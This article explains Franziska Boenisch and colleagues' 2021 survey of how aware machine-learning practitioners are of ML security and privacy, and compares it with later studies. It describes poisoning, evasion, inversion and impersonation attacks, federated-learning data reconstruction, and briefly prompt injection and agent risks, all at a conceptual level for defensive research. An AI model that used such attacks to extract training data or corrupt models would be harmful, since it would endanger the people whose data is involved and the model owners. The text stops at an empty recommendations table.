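# Franziska Boenisch's survey of security and privacy awareness among machine learning practitioners

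## What the survey asked and how it measured awareness

Machine learning (ML) programs derive their rules from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This dependence on data creates weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can add false examples to the training data, alter an input so that the program misclassifies it, or extract facts about people in the training data by repeatedly querying the finished system. Researchers have published many such attacks and defences, but there is much less research on whether the people who build ML systems know about them.

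Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) asked ML practitioners that question in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. The term "practitioners" covers anyone who works with ML, from users of ready-made libraries to designers of new models. Franziska Boenisch was then a doctoral student at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute for applied IT security. She is now on the faculty of CISPA, the Helmholtz Center for Information Security, where she works on private and trustworthy ML.

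The survey studied practitioners because they make the implementation choices that determine how exposed a model is. Defences in research papers and software libraries only help if practitioners know of them, think them relevant and implement them correctly. Boenisch and her co-authors asked about both security, which means keeping a system confidential, available and intact, and privacy, which means guarding personal data against unwanted collection, use and disclosure.

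### What earlier studies had found

By the count of *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later survey of practitioners, the first work in this direction came from Microsoft. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building ML models and to the person responsible for security, who in some organisations were the same person. Only 5 of the 28 organisations had working knowledge of attacks on ML. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 lacked the right ones to secure their ML systems. (The paper's introduction has 25 out of 28, but the detailed findings support the lower figure, because three government organisations did not answer satisfactorily.)

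The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose training data poisoning, six chose model theft, and two chose adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that much of the research literature focuses on. Many security analysts assumed that popular ML toolkits such as TensorFlow were already protected against attack. One analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, found attacks on ML "futuristic".

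Siva Kumar and colleagues counted 22 of the 28 organisations in security-sensitive fields, ten of them in cybersecurity, and included no startups. One would expect such a group to know more than most, so the low figures, if anything, overstate awareness across industry. Because the unit of study was the organisation, the interviews could not show how practitioners who know about these attacks differ from those who do not. Boenisch and colleagues add that the interviews made no real distinction between security and privacy.

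Research on ordinary software developers also gave some grounds for pessimism. Boenisch and colleagues cite experiments by Alena Naiakshina and colleagues in which computer science students used security measures significantly more only when the task explicitly required them. They also cite Rebecca Balebako and colleagues' survey of around 200 app developers, most of whom had no formal training in privacy and learned about it when their work required it. As far as Boenisch and colleagues knew, nobody had yet examined the awareness of individual ML practitioners.

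### Four attacks and fourteen defences

The questionnaire covered four attacks, including inversion, in which someone queries a trained model to extract information about its training data. For example, a gym might use face recognition to open its door for members. An attacker who could submit many images to the system and see the confidence score for each could work towards a recognisable picture of a member's face.

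In an impersonation attack, the attacker imitates a particular person's data records, either to gain access or to prepare an attack tailored to that person. For example, a caller might play a synthetic copy of a customer's voice to a bank's voice-recognition line.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts records into the data so that the model learns something wrong. If a spam filter learns from users' clicks, spammers can open thousands of accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate.

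In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged but alters an input slightly, so that the model's prediction changes but people notice nothing odd. For example, a seller of banned goods might alter a photograph of a knife so that a marketplace's automatic check classifies it as a spoon, while buyers don't notice the change.

The survey's four attacks do not include model theft, the second most feared attack in the Microsoft interviews, although two of the defences in the questionnaire exist largely to counter it. The list also predates the wide use of generative AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current terminology of NIST, the US standards agency. According to the OECD's summary, its taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems. For generative systems it adds, among other things, prompt injection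 (planting instructions in the text that a language model processes) and the security of AI agents. The 2020 questionnaire has no item on either.

The 14 defences stood in two plain lists of seven, with a short explanation beside each. By purpose they fall into five groups.

| Purpose | Defence | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Sound training data | Data sanitisation | Discards training records that may be malicious or that worsen predictions |
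| | Data provenance | Keeps a clear, protected trail of where all training data came from |
| Models that are harder to fool | Adversarial training | Adds manipulated examples to the training data, with labels that teach the model to handle them |
| | Ensemble learning | Combines several models, so that fooling one is not enough |
| | Observing model input | Checks what users feed to a deployed model for data unlike the training data |
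| Limits on extraction and copying | Smoothing prediction output | Rounds or truncates the model's output, which makes reconstruction harder |
| | Introducing delay | Slows down queries, so that copying the model takes longer |
| | Watermarking | Trains the model to react to secret triggers, by which its owner can recognise a stolen copy |
| Ordinary IT security | Access control | Gives each user or program only the access it needs |
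| | System security | Runs the model on secure servers and protected hardware |
| Privacy of the people in the data | Differential privacy | Puts a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person's data |
| | Homomorphic encryption | Performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it |
| | Federated learning | Trains a shared model on many devices that send model updates, not raw data, to a central server |
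| | Privacy-preserving record linkage | Matches records across datasets through scrambled codes, without disclosing the sensitive details |

### The pilot and the main survey

Both lists came out of a pilot study. Boenisch and colleagues emailed contacts at AI-related companies and received 41 completed questionnaires from eleven European countries. They also gave the questionnaire to 40 students in a university ML course, and 32 completed it. The pilot relied heavily on free-text questions, in which respondents described the threats to ML they knew of and ways to counter them. This format could recognize the knowledge of people who knew an attack but not its textbook name, whom a tick-box survey would count as unaware of it.

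Two researchers then independently sorted the free-text answers into categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. They resolved the remaining disagreements by discussion. The final lists were probably easier than a random draw from the research literature, because they included only attacks and defences that someone in the pilot had mentioned.

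The main survey ran online from July to October 2020. Its 25 questions took respondents a little over eleven minutes on average. They covered the respondent's background and employer, the data they worked with, their views on ML security, the four attacks, the 14 defences and eight software libraries, and the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Boenisch and her co-authors advertised the survey through their institutions' websites and social media accounts and in ML groups on Reddit and LinkedIn, and did not pay respondents.

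Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 completed the questionnaire, about 6%. The authors then removed the students, which left 83. (Students who also had an ML job could register as employees and so stay in.)

Of the 83 respondents, 64 worked in Europe, nine in North America and ten elsewhere. Eighty had at least a bachelor's degree, including 13 with a doctorate. Forty-nine (59%) had between one and three years' experience with ML, while 11 had ten years or more. About two-thirds worked for companies with more than 200 employees. The most common daily task was applying existing ML libraries, which 59 people ticked. Thirty-six developed custom ML applications and 16 wrote ML tools from scratch. The authors later grouped everyone who ticked either of these two tasks as "ML developers".

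More respondents ticked academic research as their field (48) than industrial research (39) or industry (38), though they could tick more than one. This affects how to read the paper's title, because models that never leave the laboratory need less protection. The title comes from a survey comment by a respondent who had never thought about securing their ML systems because the systems were for research, not production.

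Boenisch and colleagues compare their 83 respondents with those in a large 2020 survey by Kaggle, a data science platform, in which 91% of data scientists held a degree and 55% had less than three years' experience. The sample looks typical on both points. The authors' main worry is self-selection, because an unpaid survey with security and privacy in its title attracts people who already care about them. This would make practitioners look better informed than they are. The authors accepted that risk because payment might have drawn people who click through for the reward. The effect of the 1,377 people who left without finishing is harder to judge. Some may have quit when they discovered how little they knew, and others because they were busy. The authors present their results as a starting point and do not claim that they hold for practitioners in general.

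Boenisch's only studies of practitioners are this pilot and main survey. The computer science bibliography dblp lists no later survey or interview study of practitioners on its page *Franziska Boenisch*, updated to October 2025. Her conference papers in ML Anthology's *Boenisch, Franziska*, which run into 2026, and the 2026 publications on her CISPA page are all technical. Her closest other work on people's needs is *Privacy Needs Reflection*, a workshop paper from the same year as the survey, by Sörries, Müller-Birn and colleagues (2021), about medical researchers, physicians and patients.

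Boenisch nonetheless presented the survey as the motivation for the technical chapters on privacy in her doctoral thesis, *Secure and Private Machine Learning* (2023). In *A self-portrayal of GI Junior Fellow Franziska Boenisch* (2025), she wrote that awareness of privacy risks is low even among ML practitioners, citing only the 2021 paper as evidence.

### From tick-boxes to an awareness score

The authors wanted a single number for each respondent's awareness. They started from a definition of security awareness that combines knowledge of threats and countermeasures with an understanding of why the topic matters. They based the score only on knowledge and asked separately how important respondents thought ML security was.

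The survey measured awareness of four attacks and 14 defences, 18 items in total. For each defence, respondents could answer that they had implemented it, were familiar with it but had not implemented it, or were not familiar with it. For each attack, the highest option was having implemented a solution against it.

These answer options combine knowledge with use. A researcher who understands homomorphic encryption thoroughly but has never used it gives a lower answer than a colleague who once enabled it by following a tutorial. The answers are also self-reported, and the explanations beside the items may have raised some of them. For instance, many people could have mistaken sanitisation for the routine data cleaning they already did.

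Boenisch and colleagues combined the items using exploratory factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between answers. If people who know of poisoning attacks also tend to know of inversion attacks and data provenance, a single hidden quantity may explain all of these answers. The method estimates that quantity, called the factor, and gives each item a loading, which here is the correlation between the item and the factor.

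Two preliminary checks supported the approach. Bartlett's test showed that the items correlated with one another (p < 0.001). The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how much of that correlation the items share as a group, was a comfortable 0.84. A plot of how much each additional factor would explain suggested that one was enough, and the authors interpreted it as awareness.

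Boenisch and her colleagues kept only items with a loading above 0.45. Thirteen items passed, including all four attacks, with loadings from 0.481 for ensemble learning to 0.669 for inversion attacks. The five dropped items were adversarial training, observing model input, smoothing prediction output, federated learning and system security. Knowing about adversarial training, the most direct of the listed defences against evasion attacks, therefore doesn't raise a participant's score.

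The single factor explains 34% of the variance, so about a third of the differences between people's answers follow from their position on one hidden scale. The rest is particular to each item or is noise. The figure applies to the 13 retained items, since their squared loadings average 33.9%. Explaining a third of the variance is respectable for a questionnaire of this sort, but two people with the same score can still know quite different things.

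Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how closely the items in a scale are related, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, which is conventionally considered good. However, alpha rises with the number of items, and with 13 items, a value of 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.32 between any two. Alpha also can't distinguish real knowledge from a general tendency to tick "familiar", since either would raise it.

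The factor analysis gave each respondent a raw score, and these ran from −1.55 to 2.21. To make them easier to read, the authors stretched them onto a range from 0 to 1. The distance from lowest to highest is 3.76, so the conversion is:

score = (raw + 1.55) / 3.76

The lowest scorer gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Boenisch and colleagues write that these endpoints are relative, and that a score of 1 marks the most aware person in the survey, not someone who knows everything about secure and private ML. The conversion does no harm to comparisons within the sample, because it changes neither the order of the respondents nor any correlation between awareness and, say, years of experience.

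The arithmetic behind the awareness score does not support reading it as a level of awareness, though the paper does not spell this out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median was 0.389, which looks low. A quarter of respondents scored 0.173 or lower, and a quarter scored 0.522 or higher. The paper presents this distribution alongside its general finding that awareness was relatively low.

Raw factor scores average about zero by construction, because the method measures each person against the group's average. The formula converts zero to 1.55 / 3.76, or about 0.41. The average awareness score would therefore have been about 0.41 for any group whose lowest and highest raw scores were −1.55 and 2.21, however much its members knew. If all 83 respondents had taken a course beforehand and moved up by the same amount on every item, the method would have subtracted the higher averages and every score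 would have come out the same.

The average is below 0.5 because the top scorer was further from the group's average than the bottom scorer was. If the top scorer had skipped the survey and the runner-up's raw score had been 1.6, the average would have been just under 0.5, even with everyone else's knowledge unchanged. The median of 0.389 converts back to a raw score of about −0.09, slightly below the group's average.

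The scale would have an absolute meaning if the respondent at 0 had ticked "not familiar" for every item and the respondent at 1 had implemented everything. The respondent at 0 may well have come close to that, but the authors do not report either person's answers, so the median alone cannot show that awareness is low. Evidence for that has to come from the unscaled answers, especially the number of respondents who ticked "not familiar" for each attack and defence.

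## Who knew about the threats and who did not

Of the 83 respondents, 24%, or about 20 people, had never heard of any of the four attacks. This figure comes straight from the tick-boxes, so it does not depend on the relative scale of the awareness score. It also isn't a matter of jargon, because the questionnaire explained each attack beside its name. Boenisch and colleagues report that more than half of the respondents had at least heard of each attack, with no significant difference between the four. Only 10% to 20% had implemented a defence against each one. (The paper's text speaks of having implemented an attack, but the questionnaire asked about solutions to prevent it.)

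Boenisch and colleagues write that the 24% is in line with the Microsoft interviews. The two results are only loosely comparable, since the interviews measured working knowledge, which requires much more than having heard of an attack. The 24% is also imprecise, because even if the 83 people had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be between 16% and 34%.

Fifty-four respondents (65%) nonetheless called securing their ML models important or very important. They answered that question before reading the descriptions of the attacks, so some may have endorsed security in general without a particular threat in mind. They had also learned from the survey's introduction that it was about security, and the authors suspect that some gave the answer they thought was expected.

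The respondent quoted in the paper's title, whose systems were for research, made the remark when explaining how they had learned about ML security. Another said they had not needed the knowledge because they had not yet worked with sensitive data. Research use stops being a good reason for not knowing about the attacks once researchers publish a trained model, because anyone can then try an inversion attack on it. The paper does not report how many of the 20 people who knew none of the attacks were building systems for real use.

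### Six possible influences

Boenisch and colleagues tested whether six characteristics of the respondents went with higher or lower awareness scores.

| Characteristic | Test result | p | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of working with ML | r = .36 | < .001 | .005 |
| Being an ML developer | U = 584 | .006 | .018 |
| Company size | χ² = 15.26 | .054 | .109 |
| Working with personal data | χ² = 4.09 | .129 | .194 |
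| Rating ML security as important | r = .073 | .514 | .62 |
| Highest degree | χ² = 0.89 | .827 | .827 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the characteristic had no connection with awareness. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05. If nothing affected awareness, six independent tests at that threshold would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The authors therefore report a corrected value, p*, which they calculate by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplying each by the number of tests divided by its rank. Being an ML developer has the second-smallest p-value of the six, so its p* is .006 × 6/2 = .018.

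Experience had the clearest link with awareness (r = .36). The r in the table is a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same people agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring .36 gives .13, so years of experience account for about 13% of the variation in respondents' awareness ranks. The rest has other sources, including measurement error. With 83 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .16 to .53. The questionnaire recorded experience in broad bands, and more than half of the respondents were in the lowest one, so the test could not distinguish someone in their first year from someone in their third.

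The correlation does not show that experience causes awareness. People who care about security may be more likely to stay in the field. Experienced practitioners may also score higher because the score combines use of defences with knowledge, and they have had more chances to implement a defence.

The same applies to ML developers, who made up about half of the sample. A randomly chosen developer would score higher than a randomly chosen non-developer about two times in three. Boenisch and colleagues had expected this because they thought developers understand ML more deeply than people who only apply libraries. But developers also have more occasion to build defences and may have been in the field longer. The paper reports no analysis that separates the effect of being a developer from that of time in the field.

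### What the null results leave open

The other four tests found no significant effect, but a sample of 83 can easily miss a modest one. A test on a sample this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about .30, before any correction for multiple tests, and would miss one of .20 more than half the time. The result for perceived importance (r = .073) is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from weakly negative to about .28.

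The test for education is even less informative. Nearly all the respondents were graduates, so the survey could hardly detect an effect of having a degree. It mostly compared 12 people with bachelor's degrees, 55 with master's degrees and 13 with doctorates. The question also didn't cover field of study, so a doctorate in physics counted the same as one in ML security. The authors list among their main results that academic education seems to have no significant impact on awareness, but the data support only the narrower claim that, among graduates, people with higher degrees did not score noticeably higher.

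Company size came close to significance before the correction (p = .054). The test divided 83 people among nine size bands, some with as few as five members, and checked for any difference between bands rather than a steady rise or fall. Boenisch and colleagues doubt that the result generalises. They note that large companies can afford guidelines and training, while people in small companies have no security department and must deal with threats themselves. If both effects are real, they could partly cancel out.

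Awareness did not differ significantly by whether practitioners worked with personal data, although the authors had expected it to be highest among people who handle data directly about individuals. Those whose data related to people only indirectly had the highest average (.44), followed by those with directly personal data (.35) and those whose data had nothing to do with people (.32). The paper reports these figures as means, but they look too low for an overall average of about .41 and may be medians.

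The abstract also states that awareness does not correlate with the field of occupation. The authors could not test this because respondents could tick several fields. They compared the averages by eye and found awareness slightly higher in industry than in research.

### How respondents had learned

Sixty-one respondents (73.5%) said they had learned about ML security through practice, and 56 (67.5%) through self-study. Thirty had attended workshops or tutorials. Only 25 (30%) had learned about it at university. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the authors report that those who used more sources tended to have higher scores.

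That pattern cannot show which source works, because 15 of the 25 people who had learned at university had also ticked practice, self-study and workshops. The question also had no option for people with no knowledge, which may be why the respondent quoted in the title wrote a comment. Some of the 61 who ticked "practice" may have known little about the threats.

### A larger survey in industry

A later survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, partly checks these results. Its researchers calculated in advance that they needed 67 to 97 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, and recruited 139. Fewer than a quarter were academics without industry experience. The questionnaire covered security but not privacy in general, and it measured how relevant people considered each attack, not whether they had heard of it.

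Before naming any attack, the researchers asked participants about the most pressing security challenges in their work. The answers included 21 concerns about attacks on ML, 35 about ordinary IT security and 52 about data more broadly, such as leaks. About 29% of participants said they were knowledgeable about attacks on ML, whereas 76% in the 2020 survey had heard of at least one attack. The difference in questions probably explains much of that gap, since recognising an attack from a description is easier than claiming knowledge of a whole subject.

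Twenty-four participants (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on ML. Three described evasion, although two of them, both describing self-driving vehicles, doubted that it was deliberate. Two described poisoning. In one case, workers labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the job. The other 19 reports were too vague to classify or concerned data breaches and ordinary security incidents.

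Participants who said they knew about attacks on ML rated the real attacks as significantly more relevant than other participants did. They were not significantly more worried about a fictitious attack included as a check, which suggests that their concern reflected real knowledge. They also had more safeguards in place (p = .0024). The researchers leave open whether knowledge raises concern or concern leads people to seek knowledge.

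The 2020 survey found almost no correlation between awareness and perceived importance, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two surveys asked different things. Anyone can agree that security is important in general, but judging whether poisoning threatens one's own system takes some understanding of poisoning. The larger survey also found that general education had no effect on concern. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 12 professionals, concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in ML.

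*Machine Learning Security in Industry* found no difference in concern between technical and non-technical roles, so it could not confirm that developers are more aware. It does not refute the earlier result either, because the 2020 comparison was between people who build ML systems and people who apply ready-made libraries.

In the 2021 paper, participants' most common reason for considering poisoning irrelevant was that outsiders had no access to the training data. The researchers counted this reason 14 times. Some practitioners who ignore an attack therefore know about it and have decided that it does not apply to them.

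### Newer threats, 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies cover threats that the 2020 questionnaire left out. None can show whether awareness has risen since then, because each used different questions and a different group of participants.

Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers for *The Perils of Agency* (2026). The developers build AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Fourteen raised the risk that an agent could leak company secrets or personal information, and ten raised the risk that the tools and data it can reach could be attacked or damaged. Three mentioned attackers gaining access to the agent itself. Nine said agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices or expertise, and one of them described having to "learn on your own". The counts of risks raised may understate awareness, since a developer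 who did not mention a risk may still have known about it. But all 35 had already worked on addressing such risks, so they probably knew more than most developers.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, studied the danger that a downloaded model file contains malicious code. They did not tell participants that the survey was about security, which avoids some of the self-selection that worried Boenisch and her co-authors. They analysed responses from the 53 of 62 participants who had loaded or shared models before. Participants saw short programs that load a shared model, and 44 of the 53 (83%) worried about malicious code when a setting called "safe mode" was off. With the setting on, only 8 (15.1%) did, and half of those were cybersecurity specialists. This reassurance was partly misplaced, because the researchers had found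 ways to run malicious code despite safe mode. Most participants knew of the threat but trusted the "safe mode" label, an error that cannot be detected by asking people whether they are familiar with the threat.

The third study, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 203 people in August and September 2026 who use AI agents to write software. Of the 201 who answered the question, 147 (73%) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code that contained passwords or other secrets. The similarity to the 76% who had heard of at least one attack in 2020 is a coincidence. These developers use agents but do not necessarily build models, and having heard of an incident is different from knowing how an attack works.

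Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers let an agent act, for example by running a command or reading a sensitive file, without closely reviewing the request. Among those who knew of an incident or worrying practice, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, by contrast, people who knew about attacks had more safeguards in place, so knowing about a threat does not reliably go with taking more care.

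## Which protections practitioners used, who was responsible, and what the GDPR changed

The 2020 survey also covered what respondents did to protect their models. Boenisch and colleagues sorted the 14 defences with k-means clustering, which groups items with similar answers. They chose three groups because a fourth would have improved the fit only slightly.

| Group | Defences | What respondents reported |
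|---|---|---|
| General measures | Access control, system security, data sanitisation, data provenance, ensemble learning, observing model input | Up to half had implemented them |
| ML-specific measures | Adversarial training, smoothing prediction output, introducing delay, federated learning | Few had implemented them, though more knew of them in theory |
| Privacy and ownership methods | Differential privacy, homomorphic encryption, privacy-preserving record linkage, watermarking | Most did not know them, and very few had implemented them |

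Respondents' familiarity differed significantly between defences (p* < .001), but not between the four attacks. Grouping the defences using only respondents' answers produced groups that largely match the defences' purposes. Boenisch and her co-authors conclude that privacy methods have so far received the least attention. Federated learning doesn't fit that conclusion, because it is meant to protect the people in the data but was among the better-known measures. Watermarking doesn't fit either, because it protects the model's owner but was in the least-known group.

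Only about half of the respondents used even the most common measures, which seems low for something as basic as access control. But only 27 of the 83 listed deploying and maintaining models among their daily tasks, and someone who trains a model and hands it to a colleague may have no server to secure or user queries to monitor. The paper does not report separate figures for respondents who deployed models, so it is unclear how much of the low use was due to neglect.

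Some respondents who ticked general measures may not have been using them for security. Forty-five respondents cleaned and prepared data every day, and practitioners often combine several models to get more accurate predictions. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, for which they interviewed 15 people at European start-ups about security and asked them to draw their ML systems. In eight interviews, participants described measures that make attacks on ML harder, but they often used these for other reasons. One team, for instance, tried to improve its model by retraining it on data the model had been unsure about. Such a measure still offers some protection, but a team that does not know this may drop it once it stops improving accuracy.

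Up to half of the survey's respondents had implemented a general measure such as data sanitisation, which counters poisoning, but only 10% to 20% said they had implemented a solution against each specific attack. Some respondents apparently had useful measures without connecting them to the attacks.

### Software libraries

The questionnaire also listed eight software libraries chosen from answers in the pilot. Four support privacy: TensorFlow Privacy, PySyft, and differential privacy tools from Google and Uber. Practitioners can use the other four, CleverHans, Foolbox, AdverTorch and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, to test how well a model withstands manipulated inputs. Very few respondents had used any of the eight. About half had at least heard of TensorFlow Privacy, and fewer knew the others.

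Even the figure for TensorFlow Privacy may be too high. The questionnaire explained each attack and defence but gave only the names of the libraries, so some respondents may have recognised only the word "TensorFlow", which is also the name of a very popular ML toolkit. TensorFlow Privacy is for training models with differential privacy, which most respondents said they did not know.

Boenisch and colleagues did not ask practitioners why they had not used the libraries, but suggest that many were hard to use, suited only to narrow purposes and poorly documented. Practitioners may also have had no need for a particular library. TensorFlow Privacy, for example, is of little use to a team that builds its models in a different toolkit.

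### Federated learning as a defence

Practitioners who know and use a defence can still be less protected than they think. For example, federated learning, which the questionnaire listed as a defence, keeps raw data on the devices, but the updates that devices send are calculated from that data and carry information about it.

In work published in 2023, Boenisch and her co-authors showed that the central server collecting these updates can recover individual training records from them. They recovered some records exactly and with very little computation, although many researchers had assumed that reconstruction would be slow and inaccurate, especially when an update combined many records. A dishonest server could extract more by tampering with the shared model before sending it out.

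A second paper examined a better-protected version of federated learning, in which devices add random noise to their updates and the server is supposed to see only the combined result. Users could still lose their protection, because it depended on other devices adding their share of the noise, and the server could bring in devices that did not. Boenisch attributes this weakness mainly to an imbalance of power, since the server controls the model and chooses the participants. She says that Google stopped describing federated learning as privacy-preserving after she presented the findings there, and that it now describes it as a way to minimise data.

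Federated learning keeps raw data off the central server, which limits what a thief could steal from it, but it does not by itself protect users from whoever runs the server. A respondent who ticked "implemented" in 2020 could have understood the method as well as many researchers did at the time and still have overestimated the protection it gave.

### Who secured the models

Most respondents said that they, a group or a designated expert took care of ML security where they worked, but at some companies of every size, nobody did. In the comments, several people named the IT department or a security or data science team, and others said that whoever deployed the model was responsible.

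Boenisch and colleagues found no significant link between company size and who was responsible (p* = .182). The test could hardly have shown whether a link existed, because it spread respondents across nine size bands and five possible answers, an average of fewer than two people per combination.

The paper's discussion section also claims that practitioners responsible for ML security were likely to have a higher level of education, but the survey's statistical test does not support this (p* = .395). If each responsible practitioner is paired with each one who was not responsible, one group has the higher education level in about 53% of pairs, counting ties as half. No difference would give 50%. Years of experience made no significant difference either (p* = .212), even though experienced respondents had higher awareness scores. The survey therefore gives no clear sign that companies assigned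 the job to their most qualified people.

Interviews show how protection can be neglected even where a company has made someone responsible for it. Four of the 15 people interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues placed responsibility for attacks on ML elsewhere, for example with another team or with the client. For *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies, all of whom had worked on privacy for a consumer AI product. Five said they did not consider privacy in their own work because another team was responsible for it, and one of them, a software engineer, pointed to the legal team. Delegation is reasonable if the other team understands ML, but lawyers and IT staff may not know that a trained model can leak its training data.

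Some survey respondents left protection to their cloud provider. Asked what the GDPR had changed, one wrote "checked some boxes in AWS" (Amazon's cloud service). Another, who trained models and stored data with Google and Amazon, hoped that "their default security support is enough". The paper does not report how many respondents worked this way. In the earlier Microsoft interviews, ten of the 28 organisations relied heavily on other companies' ML services.

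A cloud provider can secure its servers and storage, but that does not stop attacks that use access the customer has deliberately granted. An inversion attack, for example, can consist entirely of permitted queries. An attacker could also poison a model by uploading bad data as an ordinary user, though one of Bieringer and colleagues' participants thought a poisoner would first have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure.

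### Ordinary security and legal compliance

Bieringer and colleagues found that participants often mixed ML security with ordinary IT security. One began by discussing evasion and ended with access keys. For another, the word "backdoor", which in ML means a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, brought to mind malicious Python modules. Participants mentioned defences in 13 of the 15 interviews, and these always included an ordinary one such as passwords or encryption.

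Participants took the threat of ordinary attacks for granted, but seven of the 15 doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability to attack their ML. However, one participant whose work involved cybersecurity had seen plenty of criminals commit semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems or the processes around them, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it.

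Thinking about ML security and ordinary security together can make sense. A thief with a stolen password may be able to alter training data, and participants tended to think about whole systems, whereas researchers usually study a single model. Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether companies should treat the two separately. But their participants confused the two even after the interviewers had shown them examples of attacks on ML, so some respondents to the 2020 survey who ticked "familiar" may also have been thinking of an ordinary break-in.

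Legal compliance played a similar role for privacy in the interviews by Lee and colleagues. Nineteen of the 35 participants gave compliance with laws and policies as a reason for their privacy work, nine mentioned business interests, and five mentioned social responsibility. When they described what privacy meant for their products, 14 mentioned leaks and unauthorised access, and ten mentioned data that could identify someone. None discussed attacks that reconstruct training data from a finished model. The interviewers deliberately avoided prompting them about risks specific to AI, so some may have known of such attacks without mentioning them.

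Compliance rules made teams consider privacy when they cared more about performance or speed. But six participants described compliance as an obstacle to doing more than the minimum, including a lead designer whose colleagues resisted her suggestions because the product already met the requirements. The paper's title quotes her. She explained that she had nothing to compare her own work with because she could not see what other companies did.

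Neither group of interviewees represents practitioners in general. Bieringer and colleagues spoke to people at companies with fewer than 200 employees and did not require them to know about security. Lee and colleagues recruited people with privacy experience, mostly at established technology companies. Both groups fell back on more familiar kinds of protection, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to one sample.

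### What the GDPR changed

Most of the 64 survey respondents who worked in the EU said that the GDPR had not changed their ML work at all, which is surprising given how prominent compliance was in those interviews.

Respondents whose data had nothing to do with individuals reported the least change from the GDPR. If one of them were paired at random with a respondent who worked with personal data, the second would have reported more change about three times in four. It made little difference whether the data related to people directly or only indirectly. Boenisch and her coauthors suspect that this is because the GDPR also protects data from which someone could re-identify a person. Even the respondents who worked with personal data did not report great changes.

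The wording of the question may have lowered these figures. The question was about changes to "machine learning security practices", so someone who had started collecting less data for legal reasons could reasonably have answered "not at all". Many respondents would also have had no ML practice from before the GDPR to compare with, because it took effect in May 2018, little more than two years before the survey, and 59% of all respondents had only one to three years' experience with ML.

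The written answers suggest that the GDPR mainly affected data handling and documentation. Respondents mentioned safer storage, access control, encryption, anonymisation, more documentation and reduced data collection. One said that the regulation mattered more for collecting data than for training or developing models. Very few described a change in the ML itself. One of these could no longer use many of the features (the inputs a model uses to make predictions) and had to solve some problems differently.

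This helps reconcile the survey with the interviews by Lee and colleagues. If most privacy work consists of handling data properly, a law can be the main reason for that work without changing model training much. General rules are also difficult to apply to a particular model. Nine of the 35 interviewees struggled to work out what privacy requirements meant for their own product.

### Deleting a person's data from a model

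The part of the GDPR that survey respondents were most uncertain about was the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. One respondent saw a contradiction, because a company must track which records belong to a person in order to delete them, but the GDPR also requires it to store only the data it needs. Article 11 addresses part of this problem, because a company that no longer needs to identify people does not have to keep extra information just to comply with the regulation.

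A harder problem is that deleting a record does not remove its influence on a model that has already learned from it. Suppose a very simple model predicts salaries by giving the average for five employees, €40,000. If the company deletes one employee's record, the stored average stays the same. Anyone who knows that the other four earn €150,000 between them can still work out the missing salary:

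5 × €40,000 − €150,000 = €50,000

A company can remove one person's record from an average by recalculating it. Removing a record's influence from a neural network is harder, because training adjusts the network's parameters (often many millions of numbers) in a long series of small steps, each starting from the result of the last. One person's record therefore also affects later adjustments based on other people's records. The surest way to remove that influence is to train the model again without the record, which can take as much computation as training it the first time.

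EU regulators now accept that a model can contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR, set out a test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, considering any means someone is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case. If a model fails the test, deleting the original record may not be enough, because the model still holds personal data. According to *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on the opinion, people can request the erasure of unlawfully processed data and authorities can order it on their own initiative, but this may be technically complex for AI models. In July 2026 the board adopted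 a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it opened to comments until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. According to the law firm Sidley Austin's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version is to replace guidance from 2014, which the board told authorities in its 2024 opinion to use when assessing models.

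## What the authors recommended and what has been tried since

Boenisch and colleagues drew five main recommendations from the survey.

| Recommendation | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
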